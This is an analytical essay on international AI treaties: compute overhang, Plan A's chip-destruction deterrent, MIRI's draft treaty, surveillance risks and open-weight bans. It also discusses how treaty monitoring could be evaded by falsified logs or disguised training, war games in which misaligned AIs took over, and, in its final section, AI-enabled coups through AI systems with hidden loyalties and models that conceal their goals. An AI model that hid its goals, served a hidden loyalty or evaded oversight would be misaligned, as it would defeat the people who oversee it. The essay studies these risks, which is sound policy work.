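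The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) quotes Trump as calling the commitment "morally binding" and "a form of protection". Connor Martin, who used to negotiate security agreements between the US government and private companies, examined the text in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The agreements he negotiated legally had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The White House text offers little protection because it says that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls, which obliges nobody to do so. It uses "will" only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

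Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audit reports. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of consequences for breaking the agreement but did not specify any. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) reported in August that the White House planned to keep its own method for vetting new models secret from everyone but a select group of companies. The public therefore cannot estimate how many dangerous models the vetting would catch.

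Earlier pledges give some idea of what to expect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored companies on eight commitments made in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The researchers used public information, so some companies may have done more than their scores suggest, but outsiders could not have known.

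Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the September commitment in many ways a positive step that leaves questions open. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented it as a start. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that it needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked. A pledge like this could relieve political pressure to legislate, but it cannot have caused the delay, because Congress was deadlocked before the signing.

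There is also little sign so far that the public feels protected. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken about ten days before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The poll was too early to measure the commitment's effect on opinion, but it suggests that the companies had little public trust to exploit.

Critics who count false confidence against a treaty should also count it against the pledges that would exist without one. But a treaty may create much more of it. Few defence ministers would close an intelligence office because six companies had signed a page of recommendations, but they might well do so after their country ratified a binding treaty with a permanent inspectorate. A treaty therefore needs much better inspections than a pledge does before anyone can safely rely on it.

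## When a treaty collapses or is enforced by force

A treaty can do harm by creating false confidence while it is in force, and it can also do harm when it ends. The chips and better methods that accumulate during a pause are called an overhang. If developers were suddenly free to use them, they could make years of progress in weeks.

A treaty with no expiry date can still end. One example, which Scher and colleagues mention, is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States withdrew from it in 2019, citing Russian violations. An AI treaty could fail in the same way, or because of a conflict unrelated to AI, such as Kokotajlo's example of a war over Taiwan.

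### How much builds up during a pause

Suppose a treaty freezes the training of new models but lets companies go on buying chips, and the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.5-fold a year. After five years, the stock has grown by a factor of

2.5⁵ ≈ 98

Researchers may find better methods in the meantime. If these make each operation 1.5 times as productive every year, each operation would accomplish 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 times as much after five years. Multiplied by the factor of 98 from new chips, this would let a developer released from the treaty do the equivalent of about 740 times as much as before. Destroying the new chips would remove the factor of 98 but not the 7.6, because people would still know the methods.

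Those growth rates are illustrative. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the actual stock at already more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* reports that it has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projected slower growth of 2.25-fold a year.

| What grows | Rate per year | Factor after five years |
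|---|---|---|
| Chip stock, illustrative | 2.5 | 98 |
| Chip stock, AI 2027 forecast | 2.25 | 58 |
| Chip stock, trend since 2022 (Emberson) | 3.3 | 391 |
| Methods, illustrative | 1.5 | 7.6 |
| Methods, historical trend (Scher and colleagues) | 3 | 243 |

The recent chip trend, growth of 3.3-fold a year, probably cannot last five years in an ordinary economy. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. If a dollar buys 35% more computing power each year, about the rate of chip improvement forecast in AI 2027, continuing the trend would take annual spending to about $87 trillion after five years, most of what the world economy produces today. Even the illustrative growth of 2.5-fold a year would take it to about $22 trillion. A pause that left the economy much as it is would therefore probably create an overhang of less than 98-fold. A treaty that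 allowed an AI-driven boom, as Plan A does, could create a larger one.

The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that rule, 98 times as much compute would make it about 25 times as fast, so a year of progress would take about two weeks. This may overstate the effect, because more compute can't speed up some steps, such as an experiment that takes a week even if many others run at the same time.

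Extra chips do not by themselves make a failed treaty worse than no treaty, since companies would have bought chips anyway. But without a treaty, companies would have used the chips as they arrived, training one model after another and finding out what went wrong with each. After a failed pause, they could skip those steps, though they would also have had five more years to prepare. Whether the extra time makes up for the skipped steps depends largely on how much researchers can learn about controlling advanced AI before anyone has built it.

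### Belrose's warnings and what has changed since

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, made the overhang argument in 2023, when campaigners were calling for a pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. Most of their proposals did not restrict hardware research. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, better hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster during a ten-year pause and 256 times faster during a twenty-year one.

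Belrose thought almost all the risk of losing control of AI came from sudden jumps. When progress is gradual, engineers can watch each new system, correct its faults and use the well-tested previous generation to help. Lifting a pause in stages would preserve some of these advantages, but Belrose doubted politicians would manage it. As other countries caught up, the pressure to lift the whole pause at once would grow.

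Belrose also expected a pause to move development to less careful people, on the assumption that it would not cover every country. Illegal laboratories would rent chips abroad. The researchers who cared least about safety would take jobs with companies in countries that had not paused, and the governments of those countries would spend heavily to get ahead. (A further argument, that a pause would hold back safety research, applies even to a treaty that never collapses.)

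The overhang argument looks different now, partly because expectations about progress without a pause have changed. Belrose expected progress to be gradual if nobody interfered. But people who, like Kokotajlo, expect AI to fully automate AI research within a few years think a sudden jump is likely even without a pause. On that view, a failed treaty may only postpone the jump rather than cause it.

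The proposals have also changed. MIRI's draft addresses both factors in the overhang, through research controls and an optional production cap that would leave room only for replacing old chips and modest expansion. The cap's effect would depend heavily on when it started. Epoch AI notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the world's AI computing power even if chips never wore out. At the illustrative rate, the stock would grow almost 16-fold during three years of negotiating a limit.

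Scher and colleagues largely agree with Belrose about displacement. They estimate that an American pause might gain six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before somebody else did, if it weren't enforced globally. This is why their draft denies chips to countries outside the agreement. Kokotajlo is less worried about China. He told 80,000 Hours that Chinese developers copy American ideas, learn from the outputs of American models and probably benefit from espionage, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

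He also responds to people who fear secret projects. If a hidden team with 1% of the world's compute could reach superintelligence in two years, then open projects with nearly all the rest could reach it in a few months without a treaty. Anyone who fears the hidden team should therefore fear the world without a treaty more.

That is a good argument for having a treaty, but a hidden project still becomes more dangerous the longer a complete halt lasts. Under a slowdown, the open projects can keep moving just fast enough to stay ahead of it, which is one reason Kokotajlo prefers a slowdown to a halt.

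### Plan A's answer: chips that a rival can destroy

Plan A allows a very large overhang to form. In its supplement, the compute stock grows about 100-fold from 2030 to the start of 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. In its "dry tinder" essay, Forethought calculates the consequences using the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how compute affects the speed of AI progress. If the deal failed in 2033, an intelligence explosion would run 25 times faster than without the deal. If it failed in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times faster, and a year of progress might take a day.

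Mutually assured compute destruction is supposed to prevent this by taking the new chips away when the deal fails. The planners suggest two methods and would prefer to use both. Engineers could build chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a code from the rival country. Or each country could put its new data centres within the other's reach, with American ones in Mongolia, for example, and Chinese ones in Canada. If troops came to seize a site, its operators would presumably wreck the chips to keep them out of enemy hands. Kokotajlo says that other countries could host the data centres if Canada refused, and that some would welcome the money and influence.

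Each country would also store a reserve of chips that its rival could not destroy, in proportion to what it had before the deal. The aim is to return every country roughly to where it started. By the end of the illustrative five-year pause, 99% of the world's compute would have been added since the pause began, so destroying the new chips would remove nearly all of the hardware overhang.

The better methods would remain after a treaty collapsed. If improving methods speeds up progress as much as increasing compute by the same factor, a 7.6-fold improvement would still make a renewed race about four times as fast. Plan A also requires companies to publish their new algorithms, including those that regulators then ban. Forethought warns that a government that broke the deal could immediately use this public list of powerful techniques.

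### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought essay, doubts the threat would work. Detection might be too slow, since an intelligence explosion that lasts a week could be over before inspectors agreed on what they were seeing. A cheating government could also copy its trained models and new methods to another site before it lost its data centres, and might use millions of expert-level AIs to look for gaps in the monitoring.

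Kokotajlo replies that under Plan A, research data centres' activity logs would appear on a public website in real time, where rival companies and governments would read them. That should expose dangerous work much sooner than monthly visits from auditors would. Publishing the logs is a weaker defence against someone who falsifies them, which is the case Davidson has in mind.

Destroying the chips may be difficult too. A cheating country could secretly disable the off switches and fly in troops to defend its foreign data centres. Davidson suggests keeping each country's forces well away from its own data centres, but this would be more complicated with more than two countries. If some European data centres were within China's reach and others within America's, the United States would need China's help to stop a European project, and could not stop China and Europe if they cheated together.

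Davidson's greatest worry is that governments would not want to use the power they had. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that attacks expects its victim to strike back. Under Plan A, the country that discovers cheating has to strike first, and the fear of retaliation gives it a reason to do nothing. It would have to destroy chip factories and robots as well as data centres, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, and by then those factories and robots might make up most of the physical economy. Davidson notes that Nvidia got export controls on its chips removed, and expects far stronger lobbying against destroying an economy.

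A rough calculation shows how much cheating might go unpunished. Let D be the loss a government expects if the rival's project ends in disaster, q the probability that it will, and C the cost of destroying everyone's chips. Assuming that destruction would certainly prevent the disaster, it is worthwhile only if

qD > C

If losing the chips, factories and robots would be 30% as bad as the disaster, a government should hold back whenever it puts the risk below 30%. As the economy depends more on AI, that percentage rises and governments have to tolerate greater risks.

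Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge and thinks it should be, because he does not want governments destroying each other's chips over a tariff. He thinks they should do so only to stop something worse, and otherwise use ordinary diplomatic pressure. In the failure he describes, a new American president who favours AI points to real progress in alignment and lets companies proceed to superintelligence. Other governments think things will probably be fine and are unwilling to wreck their economies to intervene, but the safety case turns out to be mistaken. Kokotajlo still considers this better than the present course, because the world would have had several years of slower progress in which to study the problem.

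His argument holds if the baseline is as bad as he believes, but not if a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion even without Plan A.

Kokotajlo's group has seen something similar in its war games. Of roughly 100 exercises, about ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal, and these went much better on average. But in about two of the ten, as he recalls, the players limited compute without making research transparent. They learned little about alignment, a new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Ten games cannot establish a probability, especially when the plan's supporters run them, but they do suggest that an election is more likely than a secret bunker to cause a treaty's collapse.

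### Freezing chips instead

Davidson suggests making the threat more believable by letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval after a violation. That would remove human hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone checked whether a violation had occurred.

He is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but leans toward a different plan, in which governments stop building chips and chip factories and let AI capabilities rise slowly through better methods. If that went badly, governments could add hardware later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy hardware they had already built. He also thinks his plan would better preserve the present balance of power. Plan A would bring China close to American levels of compute and publish the algorithms, so if the deal collapsed with the chips intact, China would be in a much stronger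 position to win the race.

Kokotajlo calls the alternative reasonable and says he would be happy with it, but he prefers his own version. He argues that nobody can uninvent an algorithm, and that new designs are more likely than bigger versions of old ones to defeat existing safety techniques. He also argues that spare chips would let developers use safe but inefficient systems, such as models that reason in readable language, even when a rival design needs only a tenth of the compute. A reader replying to Forethought adds that methods are less predictable than hardware and harder to govern.

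If the number of chips stops growing but methods keep improving threefold a year, the methods alone produce a 243-fold gain in five years, more than the illustrative chip overhang that the freeze was meant to avoid. Davidson's version is safer only if governments can slow research well below its historical pace, and they would have to do that without being able to count research the way they count chips.

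### Who decides that the deal has failed

*Is it Actually a Deal?*, the LessWrong critique of Plan A, raises the problem that governments could disagree about whether an AI project is dangerous, which faster detection would not solve. In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, its author contrasted the plan with nuclear deterrence, in which radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. Signs of a dangerous AI project would be more like the verdict of a panel of experts known for disagreeing. One government might see the start of an intelligence explosion where another saw ordinary research, and the accused would have grounds for saying that the danger was an excuse.

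A government whose economy depended less on AI chips than its rival's could gain by destroying both sides' chips, and an unstable leader might do so for no good reason. The critic imagines China seeking that gain, but judging by Forethought's figures, the United States might be tempted too. In Plan A's version of 2040, China has 20% of the world's compute and the United States has 35%. Of the chips in storage, China has 8% and the United States has 80%. Destroying every chip outside storage would take the United States from less than twice China's compute to ten times as much.

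Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes before they reach that point, so the critic warns that it could lead to repeated standoffs like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Kokotajlo concedes much of this. His greatest concern about the plan is that regulators might approve something dangerous. But he thinks any attempt to build superintelligence carries this risk, and that Plan A reduces it because regulators would have more time and full access to the research, and rival companies would have a motive to point out dangers. He thinks people who consider the remaining risk too high should support a complete shutdown.

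His reply is persuasive about regulators who make honest mistakes, but much less so about a government that triggers destruction to gain an advantage, because more information about the research would not stop it. The main protection is that the government would suffer losses too, and that protection weakens if one side can withstand its losses more easily. A binding rule about who may trigger destruction, and on what evidence, would help, but following it would take time, and Plan A may allow only days.

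### Cyberattacks and air strikes

MIRI's draft discusses similar devices, including mutual kill switches and chips kept in third countries, but its withdrawal clause does not require them and relies instead on Article XII's escalation from sanctions to military strikes. The article bases the use of force on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and extends that right to pre-emptive action. A government that attacks must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change another country's government.

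Scher and colleagues state all this openly because they think a clear threat deters better than a vague one and written limits make abuse less likely. They also point out that states already attack weapons programmes without such a clause. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to wreck Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and both countries bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorise such attacks.

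A treaty should therefore be compared with a world in which rival powers may sabotage each other's AI projects anyway. Some strategists expect this and call it mutual assured AI malfunction. To try to keep it stable, they would have states announce in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside.

A treaty could make such attacks less likely. Fewer projects would be worth attacking, and a suspicious government could demand an explanation and request an inspection instead of guessing from satellite pictures. A breach of a published training limit would also be easier to recognise than a bid for world domination. MIRI thinks the draft would help avert war by giving frightened governments other options to try before attacking.

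But the draft also turns many more activities into possible grounds for war. Under its presumption about oversized training runs, even a company with a harmless model could expose its country to attack. Each government judges the evidence for itself. The council that reviews attacks acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against its own strike. If the treaty tripled the number of serious confrontations, the total risk would fall only if each one were less than a third as likely to end in war.

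The threat is also least believable against the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. An air strike on a data centre in either country would be an attack on a nuclear power, and a country that had decided to abandon the treaty would be unlikely to keep its promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and either superpower would be far harder to coerce.

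Plan A's off switches are better suited to a dispute between superpowers, since disabling a chip kills nobody. Kokotajlo contrasts them with the missiles that China would need to destroy data centres in northern Virginia. He admits that using the switches could still lead to a world war, though he hopes they would offer a way out of one. One drawback is that a leader who would never order an air strike might be willing to withhold a code.

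A treaty with working inspections would probably make war between the United States and China less likely than unregulated threats of sabotage would, at least while both governments wanted to keep the treaty. MIRI's draft could easily make an attack on other countries more likely. If a country outside the agreement trained another model like DeepSeek-V3, which is over the draft's limit, members could treat that as grounds for an attack, even though companies now train such models openly.

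## Whether controlling chips would give governments tools of repression

A treaty's registers, inspectors and off switches could harm a government's own people, because a government that knows where AI chips are and how they are being used could use that knowledge for purposes other than safety. How serious this danger is depends mainly on whether inspectors need to check only the companies that make and house chips, or also what ordinary people do with AI.

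### Chips and uranium

Supporters of chip controls often compare them with controls on uranium, which few people consider oppressive. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* disputes that comparison. Its author, who writes as thedavidsj, reports playing a leading role in advising the US government on export controls for AI chips. The essay appeared before Plan A's release in July 2026 and criticises strict control of compute in general.

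Uranium in large quantities is used mainly for bombs and electricity, so a government can monitor the supply without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips, however, are a general-purpose technology. The same data centre could translate letters, help design a drug or train a dangerous model, so anyone who wants to allow some of these uses and stop others has to find out what the users are doing. The author spent months looking for a technical method that would identify the excessively risky uses while preserving nearly everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably was none. Strict control would therefore mean broad intrusion and give great power to whoever ran it.

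thedavidsj thinks it would be especially dangerous to create such a system while democracies are weakening, since politicians would be more likely to abuse it to keep themselves in office. The worst result would be a permanent authoritarian society, which the essay suggests could be worse than no future at all. The author thinks the risks of strict control are probably much greater than the risks it is meant to prevent, but does not estimate either. The essay does accept some export controls and some "know your customer" rules, which make sellers check who their buyers are.

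The contrast with uranium is sound, but it does not show that every limit on training requires broad intrusion. Inspectors can look for signs of a large training run, such as its power use and the traffic between its chips, without reading anyone's messages. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that monitors can currently tell training from inference by these signs, but that the two may become harder to separate. The essay's argument is therefore much stronger against a treaty that has to control how people use AI than against one that only limits large training runs.

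Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of the treaty they drafted, including centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers. They note that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, including of Americans, and inspects nuclear facilities. They suggest limiting the risk with narrow legal powers, shared control between countries and transparency. The example of US surveillance is not very reassuring, however, since it also shows that governments use such powers against their own citizens.

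### Plan A and controlled medicines

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which Scott Alexander wrote in July 2026 to answer critics of Plan A, describes much more ordinary rules. Chip factories and companies that buy the chips, such as Google, would register with the government and accept inspections, and the buyers would need permission to resell the chips. Data centres would also register and have to be very secure against cyberattack. Any data centre that trained AI would publish basic information, such as the size of its training runs, and prove that it was running the code it claimed. The chips would eventually get remote off switches.

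Alexander, a psychiatrist, compares this with American rules for potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. Drug manufacturers and pharmacies also have to register, pass inspections and guard against theft. The rules annoy doctors and patients with extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and nobody thinks the rules have turned the United States into a police state. Alexander expects Plan A's rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls 30% a year anyway.

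He separates the direct effects of a rule from the effects of enforcing it. Bans on cocaine led to police raids, street searches and drug cartels because huge numbers of people could make money by evading the bans. Advanced chips come from a few factories and go mostly to large companies, so the police would have little reason to search homes. This contrast is a good answer to the claim that any chip register must lead to a police state.

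The comparison works less well for the people at the end of the supply chain. Pharmacies enter each sale of a controlled medicine into a database that every doctor in the state can consult. Regulators track the medicine all the way to the patient because the patient might misuse it. If people can do serious damage with finished AI models, regulators will have a similar reason to track computing power all the way to the user.

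Plan A's main measures fall on companies, but some of them would also affect individuals:

| Measure | Who must comply | Effect on individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Registers and inspections for chips | Chip makers, buyers and data centres | Slightly higher prices |
| Published training records | AI developers | Little direct effect |
| Remote off switches | Data centres | Loss of services if a government uses them |
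| Checks on the use of finished models | AI service providers | Possible exposure of private conversations |
| Ban on new open-weight models | AI developers | No new models to run privately |
| Caps or redesign for consumer chips, if needed | Hardware makers | Higher prices or restricted computers |

Alexander lists three ways the plan would limit freedom: heavier regulation of the chip industry, a possible temporary tax on consumer hardware, and the open-weight ban. The commentary *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes another part of the plan that belongs on this list. Governments would confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, monitor it much as they would monitor data centres, and cap the production of robots. In the plan's version of 2032, a permit for one robot costs around $200,000. These rules would affect businesses more than private life, but they would extend monitoring to a large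 part of the economy.

### The American chip rules of January 2026

Alexander also argues that critics of Plan A ignored similar rules when the Trump administration adopted them. He lists five rules, which require chipmakers to check their customers, make sure those customers check their own customers, obtain promises about model weights, certify physical security, and send all their chips to an outside laboratory for testing.

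The Bureau of Industry and Security's official text, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), contains versions of these conditions, but they apply far more narrowly than his list suggests. They cover only exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The rule also loosened the previous policy. Officials normally refused such sales before, but now they review them case by case if the exporter meets the conditions.

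The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and how the buyer screens remote users of the chips. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must also verify limits on transferring model weights trained on the chips. A laboratory in the United States must review every shipment, but it can test a representative sample of the chips.

Alexander is right that governments can impose such duties without much protest. But a company can avoid these conditions by not selling to China, whereas nobody could opt out of Plan A's register, which would also cover chips used domestically. The bureau expects its rule to add only about 100 licence applications a year. It was also able to issue the rule without prior notice or public comment, which may worry anyone who fears that officials would quietly extend a treaty's controls.

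Congress is considering stricter chip controls. The proposed Chip Security Act aims to stop the smuggling of American chips by making companies verify the chips' locations, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

A better precedent for government power over AI came in June 2026. ChinaTalk reported that Claude Fable 5, a new model from the American company Anthropic, became unavailable after the US government issued an export-control order. According to Astral Codex Ten, officials feared that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, and allowed its return once Anthropic had promised more safeguards. The US government could therefore already take a leading AI model away from the public without a treaty. People would have less freedom without a treaty than critics sometimes assume, and critics should count only the powers a treaty would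 add as objections to it.

### Who could read what people ask an AI

Checking how people use AI is more intrusive than checking how companies train it. *Beyond Training* (2026) explains that inspectors would be examining individuals' queries instead of developers' computation. A person in one country might query a company based in a second, which answers from a data centre in a third, so it would often be unclear which country's privacy law applied. The paper also warns that people who support controls on training may not support monitoring of queries.

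Researchers have made some progress on the problem that thedavidsj thought was probably insoluble. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all the traffic in and out of a data centre as hashes, short codes that change if anyone alters the data but do not reveal its contents. If inspectors later asked about some of the work, the operator would have to show that its account matched the codes. This could expose undeclared computing without giving inspectors a readable copy of everything. Inspectors would still have to check separately whether the declared work was dangerous.

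Inspectors could also limit the intrusion by checking a random sample. Suppose a data centre disguises forbidden training as ordinary customer requests. If inspectors check a share s of all requests and k of them are false, the chance that they miss every false one is

(1 − s)ᵏ

If inspectors check one request in a million and five million are false, the chance that they miss every false one is about 0.7%. A service that handled a billion requests a day would have to open only about 1,000 of them, so a treaty meant only to detect large-scale training can leave most users alone. But somebody who wanted help making a biological weapon might need just a few requests, and the same inspectors would almost certainly miss them all. To prevent that kind of individual misuse, a person or program would have to scan every conversation.

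Under Plan A's privacy safeguard for consumers, called zero data retention, AI companies do not store people's questions or the answers. Critics object that the full guarantee covers very little computing power. The plan caps fully private consumer services at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, services with a weaker guarantee at 100 million, and those with no guarantee at 100 billion. The fully private share would be about one-millionth of the total.

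The critics also point out that nothing in the deal forces governments to keep the privacy promise. China would have a strong reason to check whether the United States was secretly training a dangerous model, but little reason to check whether American officials were reading Americans' conversations. The privacy protections could therefore disappear even if the treaty's inspections worked perfectly.

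Alexander replies that people already live with a great deal of surveillance, since banks monitor ordinary payments and AI companies monitor conversations. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account months earlier, after about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. The company decided not to, and after the attack a Canadian minister summoned its executives to discuss when they should go to the police. Alexander argues that people will escape this monitoring only if someone adopts Plan A, which calls for zero data retention in consumer AI.

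The Canadian case shows that AI conversations are not private now, but also that a company stood between its users and the police. Officials who want a company's records usually have to ask for them, and the company can object. Equipment that gave inspectors direct access to readable traffic would remove that obstacle. Drafters could reduce the danger by leaving readable data with the operator and giving inspectors only hashes and small samples, though a government determined to spy on its citizens could still order the operator to cooperate.

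Some defenders of Plan A expect competition to help, since people could still choose among AI companies in several countries. Companies with equally capable models might well compete on privacy. That would help people who were free to use foreign services, but a repressive government could block those services.

### When ordinary computers are enough

Alexander says Plan A would not require a licence for a phone or a laptop. It mainly regulates chips like the H100, which he says cost $40,000 each. Linking hundreds of consumer chips is a poor substitute, because they have too little memory and exchange data too slowly. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model this way would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. He argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly recruit that many devices.

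The evidence supports him for now. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models. It also noted that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on this gap staying large.

But some AI training has begun to use consumer machines. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes how the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 across thousands of chips of different kinds, some in gaming computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that when volunteers train a model over the internet, nobody controls the run from one place, so inspectors have no single company to visit. Research on verification lags behind these developments. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for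 enforcing AI agreements, excludes consumer chips and leaves to further research whether they could be used for violations.

Better methods would shrink the 5–10% figure. The next table assumes 6 billion phones and computers worldwide, an invented round number. It also assumes that the cost of training a model as capable as today's best falls by two-thirds each year, the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite.

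| Years from now | Share of today's devices needed | Number of devices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5–10% | 300–600 million |
| 3 | 0.19–0.37% | 11–22 million |
| 5 | 0.02–0.04% | 1.2–2.5 million |
| 10 | Less than 0.0002% | 5,000–10,000 |

The real numbers could be higher, because methods that work well in a data centre may not work well over the internet. Today's best models may also not be the dangerous ones. But if the trend continued for ten years, a small group could do in secret what now seems impossible even for China.

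Under Plan A, if production of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign their chips so that they could not train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s, unless AI drives an economic boom. However, doubling the efficiency of training has about the same effect as doubling the hardware, and at the historical rate, efficiency doubles in less than eight months. His reassurance about laptops therefore depends on the treaty slowing research as well as tracking chips.

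A redesigned chip would restrict what people could do with their own computers without showing the government what they were doing. Monitoring the computers would be far worse. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and consider it morally undesirable anyway. They would restrict research instead, so that training never becomes cheap enough to make monitoring seem necessary.

thedavidsj's warning is most persuasive in a world where a treaty has failed to slow research. Governments would then have to choose between letting the limits lapse and extending the controls into people's homes. A treaty could settle that choice in advance by forbidding the monitoring of personal devices, even if the limits then stopped working.

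### The ban on new open-weight models

After 2030, Plan A would stop companies from training new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This is the clearest way the plan would reduce liberty, and Alexander accepts that the loss is real. He stresses that nobody would search people's computers for existing models.

People who run a model on their own machine do not have to send their questions to a company, so no company has a record of them for a government to demand. Few people do this today, but many more can benefit, because a medium-sized business can run an open-weight model on its own servers and privacy-minded companies can offer one to customers. Defenders of open weights also compare them with strong encryption. They argue that if many ordinary people use a private tool, using it does not make anyone look suspicious, and everyone can switch to it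 if their government becomes more repressive.

The case against open-weight models is that nobody can safeguard them. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* notes that developers cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them, that users can easily remove its safety features, and that thousands of models altered this way already circulate. Anthropic could add safeguards to Fable before its return, but the developer of an open-weight model could not add them to copies people had already downloaded. In July 2026, Alexander expected open-weight models to match Fable within 6 to 12 months.

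*Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) describes a July letter in favour of open weights that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia and Amazon. The signatories argue that closed models are not inherently safe either, since criminals can steal or misuse them. Some signatories profit from wide use of AI, but the argument does not depend on their motives. Banning open weights would leave some danger in place, though a closed model's owner can at least fix faults and cut off abusive users.

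Alexander suggests that the ban might do little harm, because open-weight models could disappear anyway. The latest ones cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may be unwilling to give away models that cost $10 billion. But the ban would prevent misuse only if somebody would otherwise have released such a model, and in that case it would also take away a private tool that people could have used.

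A total ban on open-weight models may not be necessary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends allowing openness where developers and governments can manage the risks, which would let weaker models remain open. Plan A's authors have said their plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. They expect that terrorists would eventually use open-weight models to engineer pandemics, but think better biological defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

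Plan A offers open algorithms as a substitute, since any company with enough compute could use the published research to build a comparable model. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. That would make it harder for one government to censor every AI, but people would still be sending their questions to a company, so they wouldn't have the privacy of running a model at home.

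Published research would not fully replace weights for outsiders who want to check a model. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that training code and data are easier to audit than weights. In the discussion that followed, one reader said that more of today's tools for examining models work from weights alone, and one of the planners acknowledged that outsiders could not fully audit most of the training data.

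Alexander is less confident than the planners that open algorithms would protect people. He concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open weights and drop the requirement to publish research. It could also order foreign companies to block its citizens, and he notes that companies obey such orders from the United States. Some people would get around the blocks, but they would mostly be the technically skilled, who are also the most likely to run open-weight models now.

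A treaty could reduce the first of these dangers by ending the ban in any country that did not make its companies publish their research. Rival governments would have a reason to enforce this condition, because their own companies would benefit from the research, and they could easily see whether companies were publishing it. They would find it much harder to tell whether a government was blocking foreign services or reading its citizens' conversations, and would have less reason to care.

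## Whether a small group could use the treaty to seize power

Registers, permits and off switches could help a government watch its citizens more closely. They might also help a person or small group carry out a power grab, meaning the seizure or illegitimate extension of political power. A power grab could also happen without a treaty, so the objection depends on whether a treaty makes one easier.

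### How AI could help a few people take power

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and any of them might refuse or warn somebody. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that they all stay quiet is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI systems did the work of 97 of them, the chance that the other three all stay quiet would be 0.95³, or about 86%.

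Tom Davidson and his colleagues examine this danger in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, hacking and similar work, and describe three ways it could help a small group seize power.

A leader could replace people with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. In one scenario, an army buys robots in a hurry during a crisis. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, so the robots will sometimes carry out an illegal order. This could happen even if the leader wasn't planning a coup when the army bought them.

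AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced a company's engineers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to that executive, and that generation could do the same to the one after. An army might eventually buy such systems without detecting the loyalty. Researchers have already built models that conceal their goals until they can act on them, but Davidson and his colleagues say today's versions are crude, take a lot of technical work and are easy to discover.

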